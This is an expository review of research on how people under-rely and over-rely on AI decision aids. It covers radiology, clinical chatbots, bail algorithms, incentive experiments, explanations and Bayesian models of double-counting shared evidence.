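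### Too little weight and too much

The radiologists' accuracy improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, but got worse when its predictions were uncertain. Giving the AI's advice too little weight would not by itself explain the decline, because someone who moves only a quarter of the way in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth.

The second mistake was correlation neglect. The radiologist treated the AI's estimate as if it came from a separate image, although both their estimates were based on the same one. Suppose 10% of patients have some abnormality. She sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is above the 10% base rate, she treats it as further evidence of the abnormality, and the estimated weights imply that she raises her own estimate to about 50%. But if the AI's 30% is based on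 the same shadow, it is a reason to lower her estimate.

Agarwal and colleagues grouped the radiologists' assessments by how treating the AI's evidence as independent would distort that evidence. In the table, error is the gap, in percentage points, between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict. The bottom row weights their results by each group's share of assessments.

| How the AI's evidence looks if she ignores the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in error with AI | Change if she had combined the evidence correctly |
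|---|---|---|---|
| No stronger than it really is | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Stronger than it really is | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Pointing the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |
| All assessments | 100% | +0.2 | −7.7 |

The same radiologists therefore relied on the AI too little in some assessments and too much in others. In a quarter of the assessments, it improved their accuracy by less than half as much as it could have. In the rest, it made them less accurate on average, and the two effects cancelled out. A researcher would conclude from the first row alone that radiologists need to trust the AI more, and from the last group alone that they need to trust it less.

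The radiologists' average error was about 22 points, and the model's estimates in the table imply that combining the evidence correctly would have removed about a third of it. Telling them to trust the AI more would not be enough, because they would also give more weight to evidence they had already counted.

### Giving each case to a person or a machine

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's output. They calculated the best assignment for airspace opacity, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If it costs far more, radiologists should read about 51% of cases, mostly those in which the AI is unsure, and usually without its advice. Compared with having radiologists read everything unaided, this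 would lead to fewer costly mistakes and save about $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's advice with their own evidence, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees that advice.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, also argued for separate roles in a 2025 editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol. He told RSNA (2025) that medicine was "stuck between distrust and dependence".

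The calculation leaves out what happens over time. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, object that automating routine cases leaves doctors with only the hardest ones while their skills decline, a concern Bainbridge raised earlier about plant operators. On the other hand, the radiologists had little time to get used to the AI and received no feedback on their answers. With practice they might have learned to use it better, which would make advice worth giving in more cases. The experiment was too short to test either possibility.

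### Doctors with chatbots

A well-known 2024 trial seemed to show doctors making too little use of good advice from a language model. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access to it.

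Many people took this to mean that the doctors had ignored the model. Some probably did, but others may have received poor advice because they asked poor questions. The doctors had to decide for themselves what to ask, whereas when GPT-4 worked alone, the researchers wrote its instructions and gave it the whole case.

Later trials found larger benefits. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant built on GPT-4o that listened to consultations and displayed possible diagnoses without being asked. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with the assistant and some without. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it, an improvement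 of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Their first choice was right in 47.8% of consultations without the assistant and 57% with it, but this improvement was less certain.

This comparison was more favourable to the assistant than the 2024 trial was to GPT-4, because the doctors without the assistant had no reference sources. One author also works for the company that makes it. But Cusacovich and colleagues cite other recent trials in which the benefit seemed to depend on training doctors to use AI or on building it into the way they work. The disappointing result of 2024 may therefore be due more to doctors' unfamiliarity with the tool than to a lasting dislike of its advice.

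The Spanish trial also tested for over-reliance. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who did not see it. The difference was not statistically significant, but if it is real, the assistant made the doctors more accurate overall but also caused some new mistakes.

### How much judges could gain

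The most cited estimate of what people lose by relying on their own judgment comes from bail hearings. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City cases to predict which defendants would fail to return to court if released. They simulated releasing the defendants with the lowest predicted risk. If the city jailed the same share of defendants as before, crime would fall by up to 24.7%. Crime in this paper includes missing a court date. Alternatively, the city could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

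These figures assume that the algorithm makes the decisions, and judges who only receive its advice would achieve less. A judge who overrules the algorithm whenever it disagrees with her gets none of the benefit, and judges often overrule risk scores. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment had an aid that outperformed most of them, but on average they gained nothing from it.

The simulation may also overstate what the algorithm would achieve. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. If judges jailed some people because of warning signs that are missing from the records, those people are more dangerous than the algorithm predicts. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges with similar caseloads. They looked at defendants whom the lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was known, and worked out which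 of them the algorithm would have jailed to match the stricter judges' jailing rate. Judges may also care about things other than the predicted outcome, such as how serious a new offence would be, so a decision that looks like a bad prediction may reflect one of those concerns.

### What warnings could cost

A warning against trusting the aid can do harm if under-reliance is more harmful than over-reliance. Suppose the user in the earlier example reads such a warning and then changes her answer 20% less often when the aid contradicts her, whether the aid is right or wrong.

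| Out of 1,000 cases | Aid right 90% of the time | Aid right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Good corrections she now rejects | 31 | 24 |
| Bad advice she now rejects | 10 | 30 |
| Change in right decisions | −21 | +6 |

A warning that makes people reject good and bad advice in equal proportion just reduces the aid's effect. It increases accuracy only if people were less accurate with the aid than they would be alone. With the 90% aid, the warning prevents ten newsworthy mistakes but causes 31 that nobody is likely to trace back to the warning.

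This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. With the better aid, the warning would be worthwhile if a mistake caused by bad advice did more than about three times as much harm as a mistake that good advice would have prevented. That could happen if, for example, the aid's errors send healthy people to surgery, while the errors it corrects would only delay a routine test.

A warning could avoid the trade-off if it showed users which advice to doubt, as the traffic light in the trial with AI-trained physicians was meant to do. It could also prompt users to look harder at each disagreement, so that they reject more of the bad advice and less of the good. But looking harder takes time that they may have good reason to spend on something else.

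## The view that heavy reliance saves effort

Checking advice takes the user time and attention, but much of the benefit often goes to someone else. If a radiologist spends five more minutes on a scan and finds a tumour that the software missed, the patient gains far more than the radiologist, who has less time for her other scans. Some computer scientists and economists therefore explain heavy reliance as a way of saving effort rather than a result of overconfidence in the advice.

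### When accepting advice pays

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, turn this idea into a rule. A user sees the aid's advice and either accepts it or solves the case herself. A right answer earns her a reward γ, a wrong one costs her a penalty β, and solving the case costs her effort worth λ. If the aid is right with probability *q* and she is right with probability *h*, her two options are worth:

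- Accepting: *q*γ − (1 − *q*)β
- Solving: *h*γ − (1 − *h*)β − λ

Accepting is at least as good as solving when (*q* − *h*)(γ + β) ≥ −λ, which means that she should accept if

*q* ≥ *h* − λ ÷ (γ + β).

The sum γ + β is how much better off she is with a right answer than with a wrong one. Under the rule, if solving takes any effort, she should accept advice from some aids that are less accurate than she is.

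Suppose a right answer earns her $10, a wrong one costs her $10, and solving a case takes effort she values at $2. She is right 90% of the time on her own. Under the rule, she should accept advice from any aid that is right at least 80% of the time, since 0.90 − 2 ÷ 20 = 0.80. If the aid is right 82% of the time, accepting its advice is worth $6.40 per case and solving the case herself is worth $6.00. Over 100 cases, she can expect to make 18 mistakes instead of 10 but come out $40 ahead, with no false belief about the aid or herself.

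Her calculation leaves out harm to other people. Suppose a mistake costs $200 in total, most of which falls on a patient. Accepting the aid's advice in 100 cases saves $200 of effort but causes eight extra mistakes, which cost $1,600. If we replace her $20 stake in the rule with the full $200, she should accept the advice only if the aid is right at least 89% of the time. When the aid is right between 80% and 89% of the time, accepting its advice is therefore best for her but worse for society.

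The threshold for society is still slightly below her own accuracy of 90%, so a policy that stopped all reliance on aids less accurate than she is would leave society worse off in some cases.

The rule allows only two choices, but people can also check advice before accepting it. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulates users who can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked or spend effort verifying it. Even users with accurate beliefs accept some wrong answers, because checking every answer would take more effort than it was worth. An experimenter who counted those wrong answers would record over-reliance, although the users had chosen the best available policy.

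The habit could also spread among colleagues. When simulated users became more willing to accept answers unchecked after seeing their peers do so, the model's over-reliance score rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Biswas assumed this peer influence, so the result isn't evidence that it occurs in real offices.

### Paying people to think

The rule predicts that people will follow bad advice less often when they have more at stake. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants worked out which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. In one experiment, 114 people earned 1 cent for each right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other half. They followed wrong suggestions less often when they could earn 50 cents.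 The same people used the same aid at both rates, so the difference is unlikely to come from a change in what they believed about the aid.

Raising the reward for every right answer can be expensive. Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus, θ, only for right answers that users reach without accepting the advice. Its expected value is *h*θ, because the user earns it only when she is right. A bonus of λ ÷ *h* exactly offsets her effort, and she then accepts the advice only when the aid is at least as accurate as she is. In the example, that bonus is about $2.22. A $5 bonus would be too large, because she would then be better off solving every case herself even if the aid were perfect.

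Holstein and colleagues tried two bonuses with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. An AI suggested a label for each image and showed how confident it was. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right about half the time. Everyone could earn at most £1.80 on top of a fixed payment:

- The baseline group earned 6p for each right answer.
- The fixed-bonus group earned 3p for each right answer, plus 3p if they had solved the image themselves.
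- The targeted-bonus group earned 3p for each right answer, plus 6p if they had solved the image themselves and the AI's confidence was below 50%.

| | Baseline | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice without trying to solve the image | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| The same, on images that people classify better than the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
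| Accuracy on images that people classify better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images finished in five minutes | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance, but only the targeted one improved accuracy. This is partly because some people collected the fixed bonus without thinking, by choosing to solve the image and then entering the label the AI had just suggested. The rate of answers matching the AI's label was 45.4% with the fixed bonus and 17.3% at baseline. Some of these people must have reached the same answer on their own, but others wrote afterwards that they had copied the label for the money.

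The targeted bonus also slowed people down, partly because it made the task more mentally demanding. Based on the averages in the table, participants with that bonus gave about 15.4 correct answers in five minutes, compared with 16.3 at baseline. An employer who cares about each decision might accept the slower pace, but one with a backlog might not.

### Explanations

Many developers hoped that explanations would help users spot bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences that best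 supported the AI's answer.

People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. They tended to make people accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, but people judging book reviews caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw explanations.

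The effort-saving view could explain the disappointing results. If an AI wrongly calls a mixed review positive, it can still highlight a positive sentence. To find the mistake, the user has to read the rest of the review, which is the task she was trying to avoid.

Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore predicted that an explanation would help only if checking it took much less effort than doing the task. In their first experiment, with 340 people, the AI either just named an exit or also highlighted its route through the maze. The highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest (50 by 50 squares), because following a coloured line is much easier than searching for a path. When the AI instead listed its route in words ("left, up, right"), people followed bad advice about as often as with no explanation.

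In another version, the line turned blue after it passed through a wall, so people could easily see that the AI had made an illegal move. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. The sample was small, and in most real decisions wrong advice is not this easy to spot, but the result suggests that people do not follow advice they know to be wrong.

Explanations from language models are harder to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

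| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in points (95% confidence interval) | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it and its explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with short reasons | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

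Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's mistakes. The last column gives little support for that, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. GPT-4's advice was also more accurate in the format with step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the benefit of the reasoning was no longer significant. However, that analysis used fewer cases, and a regression that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured the reasoning.

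The danger of the lists of alternatives is clearer, because radiologists followed so many of their wrong first suggestions. Length alone does not explain this, since the lists and the step-by-step reasoning both ran to about 200 words. A list may have looked like the careful comparison a doctor would normally make.

### Forced reflection

Another approach is to make it harder to accept advice without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, give their own answer first or wait 30 seconds. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing" and found no significant differences between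 them.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people reject bad advice, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging by the averages, their accuracy fell slightly when the advice was good, from about 72% to 67%.

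In terms of the acceptance rule, forcing reduces the effort a user saves by accepting, because someone who has already worked out her own answer saves almost nothing by taking the aid's. If effort were the only cause of over-reliance, people who had to answer first should have followed bad advice mainly when they had no better answer of their own. But even with forcing, participants were right much less often than people who had no AI.

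Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to like and trust a system less when they did well on the cases it got wrong. The designs made participants better at choosing which ingredient to remove, whether or not they enjoyed effortful thinking. Only those who enjoyed it also became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing a replacement.

This led to a system that changes the form of its help to suit the person and the case, described in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024). Participants chose exercise programmes for fictional clients. The system learned from 142 people's decisions when to give a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, help on request or no help. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people,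 those using the version trained for accuracy did better than those who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the first experiment, participants who enjoy effortful thinking were right 75% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the AI.

The system could use information that no hospital would have, namely whether the AI was right in each case. It learned to show most of the good recommendations and hide most of the bad ones. A real system would have to rely on the AI's own confidence, which can be wrong, so the gain would probably be smaller.

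Training the system to help people learn was less successful. People learned more from it than from the version trained for accuracy in only one of the two experiments, and only if they were among those who enjoy effortful thinking less. According to Harvard's engineering school, Buçinca thinks the work also matters for laws that require human oversight of AI, such as the European Union's AI Act. Adding a person to an AI system may not reduce errors unless someone designs how the two work together.

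### When others can see who used the advice

Private costs and benefits include more than money and effort. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online job market, to categorise images. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator's ratings helped decide which 30% would be offered the same job again at double pay. In one condition the evaluator saw only each worker's accuracy, and in another also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.

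When workers knew that the evaluator could see their switches, they changed to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for other workers. They were also less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers did not become better at choosing which recommendations to accept.

The workers seem to have feared that using the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement. When Almog let them choose a trait to highlight in public feedback, they were more than twice as likely to choose confidence in their judgement if the feedback would also mention their AI use. Their fear had some basis, because when rehired workers rated others, they treated three extra switches to the AI's answer as slightly worse than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended only on how accurate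 the person they rated would be.

These concerns can create a private cost of accepting advice, which leads to under-reliance. Suppose the user in the earlier example lost $3 of reputation each time she accepted advice. That exceeds the $2 of effort she saves, so she would accept only if the aid were right at least 95% of the time, and would reject one that was right 94% of the time. If a hospital tried to catch over-reliance by tracking how often its doctors agreed with an aid, it could lead them to reject good advice.

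### Effort or mistaken belief?

The payment experiments are good evidence that people rely on aids to save effort. Participants relied on an aid less when they had more to gain from thinking, even though they had no new reason to doubt it. But most of them were online workers earning pennies per answer. Agarwal and colleagues paid some of their radiologists for accuracy and found no significant difference, so the results may not carry over to professionals.

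Incentives also reduced over-reliance without removing it. With the targeted bonus, Holstein's participants still accepted the AI's suggestion for 13.1% of the images that people classify better than the AI. Shaw and Nave's participants followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers even with payment and feedback, and money had only a small effect on Marcoccia's participants. These results suggest that mistaken belief also plays a part. They do not prove it, because larger payments might have had more effect, and even a well-informed person accepts some wrong answers when she cannot tell which they are.

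The experiments on explanations provide stronger evidence. Bansal's participants could already accept advice at the press of a button, so explanations did not make accepting it easier. If explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, it was probably because they made those answers more convincing. In the exercise experiments, people who saw only an explanation made more mistakes when the AI was wrong than people who also saw a recommendation. Yet versions of the system that often gave explanations alone also helped some people learn. Those people probably thought about the explanations, and some explanations misled them.

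Each cause needs a different remedy. The table applies the acceptance rule to three users who, working alone, are each right 90% of the time and spend $2 worth of effort per case. Each has $20 at stake at first, so she accepts the aid's advice if she thinks it is right at least 80% of the time. If the stakes rise to $100, for example because she is made liable for more of the harm, the threshold rises to 88%.

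| Aid's true accuracy | Accuracy she believes it has | At first | If she learns the true accuracy | If the stakes rise | If both happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 82% | Accepts | Accepts | Solves | Solves |
| 75% | 95% | Accepts | Solves | Accepts | Solves |
| 82% | 95% | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Solves |

The first user is only saving effort, so information does not change what she does. The second is overconfident in the aid, and higher stakes give her more reason to accept its advice because she thinks that is the best way to avoid a mistake. The third has both problems, so providing information or raising the stakes would appear to fail if her employer tried either alone.

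All three users look identical in a record of how often staff agree with the aid. An employer could start to tell them apart by asking each one how often she thinks the aid is right and comparing her answer with its actual accuracy. If her estimate is accurate, the employer could give her more time, make the advice easier to check or reward her more for catching mistakes.

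## When advice makes people decide worse

A person using a decision aid can fall short in two ways. She can be right less often than she would be alone, which means the advice has made her decisions worse. Or she can be right more often than she would be alone but less often than the aid, in which case using the aid without her would have been more accurate. Experimental results differ between these two comparisons.

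### Better than the person, worse than the aid

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the paper used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. A *g* of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

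The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated their synthesis with newer studies, all on generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the numbers. The two syntheses share almost no studies.

| Comparison (95% confidence interval) | 2024: 370 effect sizes | 2026: 1,955 effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
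| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), from 171 effect sizes |

On average, then, people with AI advice decide no worse than they would alone, but they do worse than whichever is better alone, the person or the AI. In many of these experiments, that was the AI. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a synthesis of clinical studies by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), also found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently beat the model alone.

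Results varied a lot around the averages. In the 2024 data, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The researchers suggest, plausibly but without having tested it, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

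Another possibility is that the experiments gave people no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 synthesis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers during the task. Among experiments that showed the AI's explanations, people working with the AI did worse than the better of the two alone when there was no feedback (*g* = −0.31), and probably did better when there was (*g* = +0.30, though the interval includes zero). None of the papers compared feedback with no feedback directly, so other differences between the experiments could explain the gap. But the gap fits Shaw and Nave's finding that payment and feedback together made people better at rejecting wrong answers.

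### New information minus misuse

A perfectly rational user would never do worse with advice than without it, because she could always ignore it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use this fact to split the effect of advice into two parts:

benefit of advice = value of the aid's new information − penalty for combining it badly.

The effect of advice on decisions equals its value minus a penalty. The value is the improvement a perfect user would get from adding the aid's evidence to her own. The penalty is the distance between the actual user's decisions and the perfect user's. Advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the value. The equation holds exactly for certain ways of scoring mistakes, including squared error.

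An aid's accuracy can be very different from the value of the new information it provides. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an aid each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones, using unrelated evidence. Out of 100,000 people, the doctor flags 70 who are sick and 999 who are healthy, so a patient she flags has only a 6.5% chance of having the disease. The same is true of a patient the aid flags. If treatment requires more certainty than that, neither flag is enough alone. But when both flag the same patient, the chance is 83.1%. By contrast, an accurate aid that reads the same X-ray as an expert and detects the same things tells her almost nothing new.

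The penalty depends on the mistakes people make, and Amin and colleagues focus on correlation neglect, the double counting of shared evidence. Suppose a user is estimating the size of a tumour. A scan provides as much information as she had beforehand, and the aid has half as much information as the scan. Their formulas give the following average squared errors, on a scale where her error with the scan alone is 0.500.

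| Overlap | Error if she combined the evidence perfectly | Value of new information | Penalty | Her actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.430 | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.432 |
| 80% | 0.493 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.528 |

High overlap hurts the decision-maker in two ways, because the aid provides less new information and she exaggerates it more. In this version of the model, an aid always helps if overlap is below one half, but a weak aid does harm if overlap is above one half.

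### Counting the same clues twice

Kong and colleagues, the same six researchers, adapted the model to decisions with two options. They describe evidence as a collection of clues, and they measure the user's capability, τ_H, and the aid's capability, τ_A, by how much their clues reveal. When the two options are equally likely at the start, someone with capability τ who works alone has

accuracy = Φ(√(τ ÷ 2)),

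where Φ is the normal distribution function, which converts a score into a probability. A score of 0 means 50% accuracy, a score of 1 means 84.1% and a score of 2 means 97.7%.

If the user ignores the overlap, λ, and gives the advice full weight, her score is

(τ_H + τ_A) ÷ √(2(τ_H + τ_A + 2λτ_A)).

The numerator is the total strength of the evidence she thinks she has. The denominator is the noise in that evidence, where the term 2λτ_A is the extra noise from counting shared clues twice. With no overlap, that term disappears and she does as well as one person who held all the clues.

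Suppose she has 20 equally informative clues. Her capability is then τ_H = 2, and she is right 84.1% of the time on her own. The aid has five clues (τ_A = 0.5) and is right 69.1% of the time. If one of its clues is also hers (λ = 0.2), the advice raises her accuracy to about 85.9%. If four are also hers (λ = 0.8), the advice lowers her accuracy to about 83.5%.

In the second case she gains one new clue, but four of her old ones now count double. Those four are no more reliable than her other 16, so when they mislead her, they are more likely to outweigh the rest.

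Double counting lowers this user's accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points when she gives the advice full weight, even if she already has every clue the aid has. Giving the advice too much weight can lower her accuracy far more. Kong and colleagues represent this with a trust parameter that multiplies the weight on the aid's evidence. The table shows her accuracy at different levels of trust if she still ignores the overlap.

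| Weight she gives the advice | Accuracy at 20% overlap | Accuracy at 80% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| One quarter | 85.1% | 84.3% |
| Full | 85.9% | 83.5% |
| Double | 84.4% | 81.5% |

At 80% overlap, a weight of one quarter is the best she could choose. She still does not realise that the aid is repeating her own evidence, but because she distrusts it, the repetition does little harm. At 20% overlap, the same distrust lowers her accuracy by almost a percentage point, because most of the evidence she is discounting is new. A campaign to make users trust an aid more could therefore raise accuracy in one hospital department and lower it in another, even if both use the same aid and have equally skilled staff.

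### Use both, withhold the aid or let it decide

The model divides cases into three regions, according to whether the user with the aid, the user alone or the aid alone is most accurate. For a user who ignores overlap and gives the advice full weight:

- The employer should withhold the aid if τ_A is below (2λ − 1)τ_H. This can happen only if overlap is above one half.
- The aid should decide alone if τ_A is above τ_H × (1 + √(1 + 8λ)) ÷ 4λ.
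- Between these limits, the user should decide with the aid's advice.

The next table follows the same user at 80% overlap as the aid improves.

| Aid's capability, τ_A | Aid alone | User with aid | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.8% | 83.8% | User alone (84.1%) |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 83.5% | User alone (84.1%) |
| 1.2 | 78.1% | 84.1% | User, with or without the aid |
| 2.0 | 84.1% | 85.4% | User with aid |
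| 2.4 | 86.3% | 86.1% | Aid alone |

From the first row to the second, the user's decisions get worse even though the aid improves. A very weak aid has so few clues that repeating hers barely matters. A slightly stronger one repeats more of her clues, which she then counts twice, and adds few new ones. The harm fades as the aid improves further, partly because it adds more new clues and partly because it repeats most of what she knows. When she counts nearly all her clues twice, none of them gets too much weight relative to the others.

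The last row shows the opposite problem. The aid is now better than she is, but her double counting makes her decisions slightly worse than its advice. If she combined the evidence perfectly, she would always do at least as well as the aid, so Amin and colleagues attribute any shortfall to the way people use advice. On that reasoning, the −0.54 in the 2024 synthesis measures misuse of advice.

Distrust protects a user from weak aids, but it also means that an aid doesn't need to be as accurate to outperform her on its own. At 20% overlap, a user who gives the advice full weight makes better decisions than the aid alone until the aid is right about 96% of the time. For a user who gives it a quarter of that weight, that point is about 89%.

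In both papers, the researchers expect overlap to depend more on the field than on the quality of the aid. If a better model only collects more clues from the same pool, such as past scans and test results, the share of its clues that doctors already have will stay about the same. A model that uses a new source, such as a new sensor, could have less overlap. They therefore recommend training the aids to predict what users miss. An aid trained this way could be more useful to a doctor than a more accurate rival.

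### What ChatBench shows

Kong and colleagues estimated trust and overlap from *ChatBench*, a dataset by Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) of 643 online workers' answers to 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers could chat with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta, and earned 10 cents for each right answer. The estimates use 2,199 answers from 315 of the workers, who had first answered the same question alone and then received a definite recommendation.

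These workers were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with a chatbot, a gain of 21 percentage points.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Worker with chatbot | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Estimated overlap | 7% | 13% |

GPT-4o was more accurate by itself than the workers it assisted, so if accuracy were all that mattered, it should have made the decisions without them. With Llama, the difference was too small to tell which was more accurate.

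Workers gave the chatbot's evidence an estimated weight of 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322), about a quarter of the proper weight. When GPT-4o disagreed with a worker's first answer, the worker switched to GPT-4o's answer about 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right took GPT-4o's about 92% of the time and raised accuracy by 2.6 points, to 87.7%. For Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The rule used only the worker's confidence and how often Llama got that question right, whereas the workers could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong.

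The estimate of a quarter is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of a chatbot's evidence by how often it answered the question correctly in up to 50 separate runs, a figure workers never saw. If GPT-4o gets a question right in all 50 runs, its evidence counts as nearly conclusive, but the worker sees only one reply, which may look no more convincing than any other. Some of the apparent distrust could therefore be a reasonable response to not knowing how reliable the reply was.

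Workers were less accurate than GPT-4o alone mainly because it often didn't give them the right answer, rather than because they ignored its advice. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which a worker got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o had given the worker the right answer in only 36% of them. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the worker had left out part of the problem or asked a different question. The doctors in Goh's 2024 trial may have had the same trouble. Kong's sample leaves out conversations without a clear answer, so it misses part of this effect.

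ChatBench also provides little evidence about when advice does harm. With a weight of 0.285, the model predicts harm only if overlap is above about 86%, and the estimates are far lower. A second method put overlap at 48% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama, which reverses the order of the two but keeps both well below that threshold. The data are inconsistent with the assumption that workers ignore overlap completely, but the two methods give different estimates of how much of it they notice. The best evidence for double counting in professional work is still the experiment with 227 radiologists.

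### What stronger systems change

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b both date from 2024, and today's leading models are far more capable. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) makes a similar point about the 2024 synthesis, whose experiments mostly used simple classifiers that predate current language models.

In the model, the capability below which an aid should be withheld is never higher than the user's own, whatever the overlap and however much she trusts the aid. An aid that is more accurate than its user should therefore never make her less accurate than she was alone. As aids improve, there should be fewer settings in which advice does harm and more in which the aid would do better by itself.

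The evidence so far partly supports this. In the 2026 synthesis, which covers newer systems than the 2024 one, the human-AI combination falls further behind the better of the two alone, although the two syntheses' confidence intervals overlap. In ChatBench, however, workers gained less from a stronger model than its test scores implied. GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama when each worked alone, but people using GPT-4o scored only 5 to 9 points higher than people using Llama. A hospital that replaces its aid with a much better one may see a similarly modest improvement.

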